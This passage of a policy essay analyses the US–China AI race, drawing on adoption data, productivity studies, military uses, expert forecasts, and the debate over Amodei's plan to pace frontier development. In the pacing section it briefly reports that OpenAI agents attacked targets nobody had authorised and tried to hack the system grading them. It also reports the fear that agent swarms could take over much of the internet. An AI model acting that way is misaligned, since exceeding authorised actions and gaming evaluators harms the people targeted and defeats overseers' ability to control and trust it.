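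The calculation assumes that attackers switch to an open-weight model the day it appears. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) warns against this, because the lag between two releases, the time attackers need to find an adequate substitute, and the time until a real attack or repair are all different. The rise in attacks from September is suggestive, but cheaper tools and resold access to closed models may explain it as well as any single release does. There was also a run of critical flaws in October, which people called "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) suggests that the strain on emergency security teams is a sign that the system is working, since more people are trying to patch the internet.

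### Who uses AI more

A lead in AI models spreads through the wider economy only if people use the models. China has made widespread use an explicit goal. The State Council's AI+ Initiative, published in August 2025, aims for AI agents and new smart devices to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. But meeting these targets would not necessarily mean that people are using AI productively, since a new phone with an AI assistant may count even if its owner never gets any work done with the assistant.

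American figures have similar problems. In autumn 2025 the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had recently used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 per cent said yes. When it asked instead about AI in any business function, about 17 per cent did. Surveys of the public, including those from the Pew Research Center and CNNIC, China's official source of internet statistics, vary as much. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counts robots rather than AI use.

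| Who counted, and when | United States | China | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, autumn 2025 | About 10% of firms | – | Recent use of AI in producing goods or services |
| Census Bureau, late 2025 | About 17% of firms | – | Recent use of AI in any business function |
| Pew, early 2025 | 34% of adults | – | Having ever used ChatGPT |
| CNNIC, June 2025 | – | 515 million people, or 36.5% of the population | Users of any generative AI product |
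| IFR, 2024 | 34,200 | 295,000 | Industrial robots installed during the year |

The shares of the public can't show which country is ahead, even though they look almost identical, because Pew asked adults about one product and CNNIC counted people of all ages using any product. Use has also grown a great deal since. Microsoft estimated the share of working-age people in each country who used AI in the second half of 2025. The United States came 24th, with about 28 per cent, while the United Arab Emirates came first, with 64 per cent. Microsoft has less data on what people do on Chinese platforms, so its estimates are least suited to comparisons with China. They are still good evidence that building the best models doesn't automatically put a country first in using them.

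China installed more than eight times as many industrial robots as America in 2024. Most industrial robots repeat programmed movements and don't depend on frontier AI. But a country with many robots, and with suppliers of motors, sensors and batteries, has more places to use better AI when it arrives.

Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. Brookings reports that Unitree, a Chinese company, made over 5,000 of them in 2025, and that the carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are testing them on assembly lines. The production figure doesn't separate robots in university laboratories from those doing regular work. Chinese local governments have helped set up centres where people operate robots by hand to produce training data. American companies lead in driverless cars and have some of the best models for controlling robots, but may struggle to manufacture at China's scale.

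### Does useful work need the best model?

Experiments have found productivity gains from models that are now obsolete. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose software used a version of GPT-3 to suggest replies. The agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour, and beginners gained most. In three trials with nearly 5,000 software developers, which Mosk cites, an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about a quarter, again mostly among junior staff.

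When AI speeds up a single task, the gain in finished output is often smaller. Mosk also cites research showing that the benefits of AI coding tools shrink between writing software and shipping it, because people still have to review and release the code. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, even though they believed the tools had made them faster. Today's coding agents are far better, so that result is weak evidence of their effect now. But the developers' misjudgement is still a good reason to measure output instead of asking people how productive they feel.

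Very few studies vary the quality of the model. An exception is *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), which gave 300 professional translators models of different sizes. Each tenfold increase in the compute used to train a model cut the time per task by 12.3 per cent. If better methods and bigger budgets together multiply effective training compute 15-fold a year, as in the earlier waiting-time calculation, four months are worth a factor of about 2.5:

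1 − 0.877^(log₁₀ 2.5) ≈ 5%

A two-year lead would save about 27 per cent. Even the weaker models were decent at translation, and the relationship may not hold for today's models, but the figure gives a sense of scale. In routine office work, a lead of a few months is probably worth a few per cent, which good training or a well-designed workflow could easily outweigh.

The advantage is much larger for tasks that are almost impossible until a model passes some threshold of capability. Mozilla's tenfold increase and the attack on HAWK are examples. Research, security and the design of new technology probably contain many such tasks, and an economy that relies on them gains more from frontier models than one that mostly automates paperwork. However, other models can later pass the same thresholds. By August 2026, SemiAnalysis judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent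 tasks that had brought Anthropic annualised revenue above $65 billion.

Mosk cites two findings that support the same view. Chinese organisations adopt generative AI quickly, and AI has had a larger effect on drug development in Chinese firms than elsewhere. Weaker models haven't stopped Chinese firms from benefiting. Ding's historical theory would predict this, since he expects the gains to go to countries that spread a technology widely.

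### Who supplies the rest of the world

Brookings reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and that more developers now base new models on Chinese models than on American ones. Airbnb, an American company, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Downloads are a loose measure of use, because an automated system can download a model repeatedly and a company may serve millions of customers from one copy. Developers' continued building on Chinese models is stronger evidence that they are being adopted.

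Most of the money and hardware is still American. By Synergy Research Group's count, Amazon, Microsoft and Google held over 60 per cent of the world cloud infrastructure market in 2025. But Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding abroad, especially in emerging markets. A bank in Jakarta might therefore run a Chinese model on Nvidia chips in an American company's data centre, and it's unclear which country would have the influence.

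Suppliers have set technical conventions, but these have brought them less control than one might expect. Like the British track gauge, a convention can last a long time without giving its inventor much power. Programmers write AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's system for controlling its chips. This standard made Nvidia strong, but Huawei has made its latest chips more compatible with it so that customers can switch. In 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to other software. OpenAI and Google adopted it within months, and anyone can use it with a Chinese model.

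A government's power to regulate AI companies has depended more on the size of its market than on whether the best models are built there. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, although Europe builds few of the best ones. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the accompanying code of practice because they want European customers. Meta refused to sign the code but still has to obey the law.

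Hardware gives a supplier more direct control. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, the deal included security commitments, and G42 had already agreed to remove Huawei equipment. These conditions had real effects in a third country, but they depended on G42 being unable to buy comparable chips elsewhere. This control will last only as long as the shortage of alternatives does.

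Developers have less control over models that people can download. DeepSeek's R1 avoided subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, but within weeks the American company Perplexity had published a retrained version that discussed them. Few users will retrain a model, so a developer's choices probably still shape what many people read. There is little evidence yet that those choices change a country's politics or laws.

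### What other countries can do

A country outside the United States and China can rent the best models, but the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how suddenly they can become unavailable. It can also run an open-weight model at home, if it has the chips, or train its own, which is very expensive and usually produces a worse model. Most governments would be sensible to combine these options.

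Singapore's national AI programme builds models for South-East Asian languages by adapting open-weight models developed by others. In 2025 it released a version based on Qwen, having earlier used American models, and it can switch again if a better model appears. The French company Mistral trains its own models, and ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025. Mistral gives Europe a fallback, though its models are not at the frontier.

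A government can also bargain for early access. Britain's AISI gets to test leading American models because it is good at testing, so the British government learns about new dangers sooner. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, 2026, *Expanding Project Glasswing*). According to Mosk, these included some in more than 15 countries. But each of these arrangements depends on the goodwill of a company and, since June, of the US government.

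In security, open-weight models are already a useful fallback. A country with its own chips and a few skilled teams could use one to search its government's software for flaws. It would find fewer flaws than the leader would, but the Glasswing backlog suggests it would probably still find more than it could fix.

### Armed forces

The best-documented military uses of AI involve small, specialised systems. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that image-recognition software from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017, had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. In Ukraine, cheap drones use AI to steer themselves over the last stretch to a target when jamming cuts off the pilot. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, reports that this can raise the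 share of drones that hit from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The software runs on a small chip inside the drone, and neither side needs a frontier model for it.

There is much less public evidence about frontier models in combat. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Claude during the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but it did not report what difference Claude made. Staff officers probably use such models to summarise intelligence and draft plans, and outsiders can't measure how much better they do this work with this year's model than with last year's.

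Contracts and demonstrations show that the United States and China intend to use AI militarily, but they don't establish that either country's army fights better because of frontier AI. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop military uses of their models. Researchers linked to the Chinese army have published work on a military chatbot built on an old open-weight model from Meta. Chinese companies have demonstrated drone swarms and armed robot dogs.

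In 2023 Pentagon officials promised that the Replicator programme would field thousands of cheap autonomous weapons within two years, but the armed forces had received only hundreds by the deadline. The delay suggests why a good plan can take so long to have an effect. Anthropic's claim that an army could field a new AI capability within weeks may hold for software on existing computers, but it doesn't hold for anything that needs a new weapon, as one would expect from Fearon's argument about drone swarms.

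A lead in AI models cannot replace the parts and factories needed to make weapons. Drones need motors, batteries, cameras and magnets, and Chinese firms dominate the supply of most of these. When Beijing imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, in October 2024, the company had to ration batteries to one per drone. The United States also wanted to make 100,000 artillery shells a month by October 2025 but was making about 40,000 that year. It had stopped producing TNT, which is used to fill shells, in 1986.

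Better AI can still partly make up for lower drone production. On Bondar's figures, an army needs about 670 drones to hit 100 targets if they hit 15 per cent of the time, but about 130 if they hit 75 per cent of the time. While only one side has the better guidance, it is worth a fivefold increase in production. But if the software runs on cheap drones, the enemy can capture it whenever one crashes. Once both sides have it, the army with more drones regains the advantage, and at present China is much better placed to build them.

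## Expert forecasts and the dispute over slowing down

There is little direct evidence of what a lead in frontier AI is worth, so governments rely heavily on expert judgement. Some experts have put dates or durations on the gap between the United States and China, and enough time has passed to check their estimates.

### The record since 2017

Eric Schmidt, who chaired the national commission on AI, has changed his estimate of America's lead over China several times. In November 2017 he told a CNAS conference that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. China had not caught up by 2020 or pulled ahead by 2025, at least in frontier models. In 2021 his commission warned that China could overtake America within a decade if trends didn't change. In May 2024 Schmidt put the United States "two or three years" ahead, which he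 called an eternity in his field. That December he told ABC News that he used to think America was a couple of years ahead, but that China had caught up remarkably in the past six months.

His two statements from 2024 are hard to reconcile. Chinese laboratories would have had to make 25 months of progress in seven months to cut the gap from two years in May to six months in December. Epoch AI's measurements, which put the gap at between four and 14 months since 2023, suggest that the May estimate was the wrong one.

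Others have a mixed record too. The table includes a remark that Dario Amodei made to ChinaTalk soon after DeepSeek released R1.

| Who | When | Estimate or forecast | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai-Fu Lee, investor and former head of Google China | 2018 | Within five years China would lead in consumer internet AI and machine perception, and draw level in autonomous machines | From late 2022 the contest shifted to large general-purpose models, where American companies led |
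| Joe Tsai, chairman of Alibaba | April 2024 | China is two years behind | DeepSeek V3 was about ten months behind that December |
| Dario Amodei | Early 2025 | One Chinese company can build near-frontier models, against three to five American ones | By July 2026 DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot had each come within four months of the frontier on Artificial Analysis's scores |
| Kai-Fu Lee | March 2025 | China is three months behind in some core technologies | Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models was three months in October |
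| David Sacks, White House adviser | June 2025 | China is three to six months behind | The same, though the lag in cybersecurity was longer |
| Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia | November 2025 | China "is going to win the AI race", softened within hours to "nanoseconds behind" | A year later no Chinese model was in the top ten on Artificial Analysis's main index |

The estimates from 2025 were fairly good, probably because by then anyone could test the Chinese models. The long-range forecasts did worse. Lee argued in his 2018 book that the age of discovery in AI was over and that China would gain from an age of implementation, but four years later ChatGPT made discovery matter again. This fits the psychologist Philip Tetlock's two-decade study of 284 political experts, who knew a great deal about the present but whose forecasts were often no better than simple extrapolation.

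Predictions based on compute have also been wrong. In 2025 Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that America had ten times as much compute as China, and inferred a lead of one to two years. Later estimates of the ratio were similar, but the best Chinese models of 2026 trailed by only a few months.

Many of these people also had something to gain. Huang wanted permission to sell chips to China, and Amodei wants tighter chip controls. Some forecasts are too vague to check. In January 2026 Amodei described China as the country most likely to surpass the United States in AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), but he gave neither a date nor a probability.

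Chinese insiders have often been more pessimistic about China than Americans have. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that China's real gap with America was between originality and imitation, not the one or two years people talked about, and that China would always be a follower unless this changed. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at under 20 per cent. Both men competed for chips and investment, which gave them reason to stress how far China had to go. But they knew far more than outsiders about what Chinese laboratories were keeping private.

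### What surveys ask

Surveys might average out individual interests, but the largest ones don't cover whether a national lead would be decisive. The closest is the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which more than half thought explosive progress at least as likely as not. Its organisers wrote to people who had published at leading AI venues, and about 15 per cent replied. When asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, 73 per cent of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for one in which authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations.

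That is some support for the idea that it matters who has powerful AI, but it doesn't show whether a lead of six months or two years would give one country lasting power over another. AI researchers also have no special knowledge of missile submarines or alliances, so even a well-worded survey question would need to be put to military planners and economists too.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

The size of the gap became an urgent practical question in September 2026, when Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly than they could. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

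Two developments changed Amodei's mind. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors. And in the incident that reached Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

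His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would admit outside evaluators and give them roughly the access an employee has, so that they could inspect its training methods as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply in which Sam Altman agreed that pacing is needed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

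Amodei added the condition that democracies could slow down only by the size of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and might allow China to dominate democracies militarily. This condition is hard to reconcile with his hope that slowing down would give safety research "an extra year or two". In early December the best Chinese models were about three months behind. By Amodei's own rule, America can't slow down by a year unless its lead grows or China slows down as well. Nobody yet has the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to secure with tighter controls, which would allow a slowdown of about the length Amodei wants.

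### What the second essay changed

On 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation for the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block a dangerous model, even one that a company used only internally. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

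The most concrete addition was a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. This is meant to prevent a fully automatic cycle in which each AI builds its successor without human understanding, while still allowing more ordinary uses of AI in research.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the rule's effect using an AI Futures Project model of AI progress. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, but they suggest that a modest-sounding rule could use up most or all of a three-month lead if China didn't adopt it.

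Anthropic's voluntary steps would cause much shorter delays. It is trying out a 14-day waiting period, which Lifland thinks would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it continued throughout the take-off. He expects a six-week delay to a large training run to push dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue.

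Amodei's position on China also became less rigid, or at least less prominent. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three bills on export controls. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and to leave AI companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees with all of this but doubts that careful management can make the risks very small.

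Lifland objects that safety research needs many years, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that America was serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume, but as slowly as America could without losing. His disagreement with Amodei is largely about how long it takes to make advanced AI safe. But even Amodei's estimate of a year or two is longer than the present lead, so Amodei's plan depends more on China's behaviour than the second essay's brief treatment of it suggests.

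### How much slowing the United States can afford

President Trump responded to the first essay by declaring that whoever wins AI wins. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees and says a country can win either by supplying the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. He thinks pacing threatens both. Inspections and recalls are hard to apply to a model that anyone can download, and China already leads in open-weight models, with three billion downloads of Qwen in six months.

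Leavy is right that strict controls on releases would fit badly with open weights. But his argument about superintelligence depends on the winner being able to control what it built, which Amodei doubts. Download counts are also weak evidence of who is closer to superintelligence, because they measure distribution.

Before Amodei's proposal, most safety rules under discussion were too small to affect the race much. Astral Codex Ten estimated that requirements such as publishing safety policies and testing for dangerous abilities would add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training. That would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8. If efficiency and budgets together improve 15-fold a year, as in the earlier waiting-time calculation, a 2 per cent cost amounts to about three days:

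365 × ln 1.02 / ln 15 ≈ 2.7

Astral Codex Ten points out that some people who call such rules a gift to China also favour selling it advanced chips, which would shrink the American advantage far more than the rules would. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but one can't use the cost of those rules to defend a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

Parrack offers a better defence of pacing, because he considers how fast each country can move as well as how far ahead it is. He defines pacing as limiting the compute that laboratories use for research while they continue to deploy AI. A country with several times its rival's compute could slow down considerably and still do research faster. He adds that racing can itself cause delays. Safety failures led OpenAI to pause training and cancel a release, which set it back weeks or months, so a steadier pace might not be much slower. That seems plausible,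 though we can't tell from one company's setbacks how much time pacing would save the others.

Parrack suggests that America could spend twice as much compute on research as China and still extend its lead. In the one-line model of a lead, that depends on copying. Suppose an American laboratory works 1.9 times as fast as its rival and stays four months ahead, which means that the rival closes about 22 per cent of the gap each month. With only twice the rival's research compute, it would work about 1.4 times as fast, and its lead would settle at about two months:

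0.42 / 0.22 ≈ 1.9

The lead would therefore halve unless American laboratories also kept their secrets better. Parrack partly anticipates this, since he calls the lead "functionally illusory" while China can steal models or methods. He wants laboratories to use the time gained by pacing to improve their security. If they could halve the rate of copying, the slower laboratory would keep its four-month lead. Pacing looks acceptable in that case, but much less so if the laboratories remain easy to copy.

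In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) thinks the whole discussion is too vague about what a lead is. He asks whether a given advantage works outside a benchmark, whether the other side can counter it, and whether it will survive the next release. By his standard, an advantage in offensive cyber capability that the victim can't defend against would matter far more than a place on a leaderboard.

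Amodei's rule that democracies may slow down only by the size of their lead is hard to apply, because someone has to choose how to measure that lead. In late 2026 the lead could have been three months or six depending on the test, and neither figure included any private models.

### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but doesn't think AI companies should design their own supervision. Anthropic was ahead commercially and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf argues that each part of the plan would benefit it. Banks must admit government supervisors by law, whereas evaluators invited by a company might hope to work there, especially when Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Karpf compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron.

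In his second essay, Amodei answers part of this criticism by calling for compulsory evaluators and government power to block models. These measures don't remove the conflict of interest, since a company that already meets a standard gains when the law imposes it on rivals. METR's October assessment of Anthropic provides some evidence for each side, because the company let outsiders examine its internal data but decided how much of their evidence to redact.

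### Whether belief in a race creates one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at Cambridge, warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race was under way. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) finds little evidence that China is racing towards a decisive form of AI. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, similarly argues that American leaders who expect a decisive winner cut China off from chips and invest heavily in their own laboratories. In his account, Chinese leaders conclude that America is seeking dominance and invest more themselves, and Americans then cite that response as proof that they were right.

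Astral Codex Ten describes China as a "fast follower" that accepts somewhat weaker models because it expects to win by using them better, and argues that Beijing wouldn't be so relaxed if it believed in superintelligence. If that is true, American officials who keep saying that the first country to reach superintelligence will rule the world may eventually persuade Beijing to abandon a strategy that suits Washington. Bauschard adds that Chinese leaders might respond to a large American lead by acting against Taiwan while they still could.

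The usual reply is that rivals would race anyway. China published its national AI plan in 2017, before America restricted its access to chips, and DeepSeek set out to build AGI without American prompting. American companies also race one another, and would do so even if China had no AI industry. These are good reasons to expect competition to continue whatever anyone called it, but weaker evidence for an all-out national race for superintelligence, which Beijing has not obviously joined even after four years of export controls.

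The best policy depends heavily on how likely a rival is to race regardless. Taken literally, the scores in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game give each country 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If China has a probability *q* of racing whatever America does, and otherwise copies America's choice, then racing gives America 2 and holding back gives it an average of 3(1 − *q*). Holding back is therefore better if *q* is below one in three. Different scores would move the threshold, but the example shows how different assumptions about China lead the two sides to opposite conclusions. People who expect China to race regardless think restraint would give it an advantage, while those who think it is responding to America consider racing the mistake.

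Chinese officials have at least said they want restraint. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that nobody can step on the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. Such remarks are easy to make, but America can only find out whether the officials mean them by negotiating.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The two governments began to do so in September 2026, when they agreed during Xi's state visit to Washington to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained what would count as an incident or what one side would have to tell the other.

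The White House said that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese State Council called it "AI" in its version of the same commitments, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The leaders also differed on the danger. According to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Xi wanted the technology to develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it might threaten humanity.

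Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not agree on a definition. The United States had tightened its chip restrictions shortly before the meeting, so it was seeking cooperation on safety while trying to extend its lead, much as Amodei recommends.

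The most specific commitment came out a day later, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Reports of the agreement relied on his account. Presidents Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in Lima in November 2024, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the White House included it in its official account of the meeting.

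Neither government has explained how the new understanding would work, as Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). An officer is involved in the decision whether they spend an hour checking one target or a minute approving a list of 50. Nothing the two countries announced in September or November limits how fast either may develop AI.
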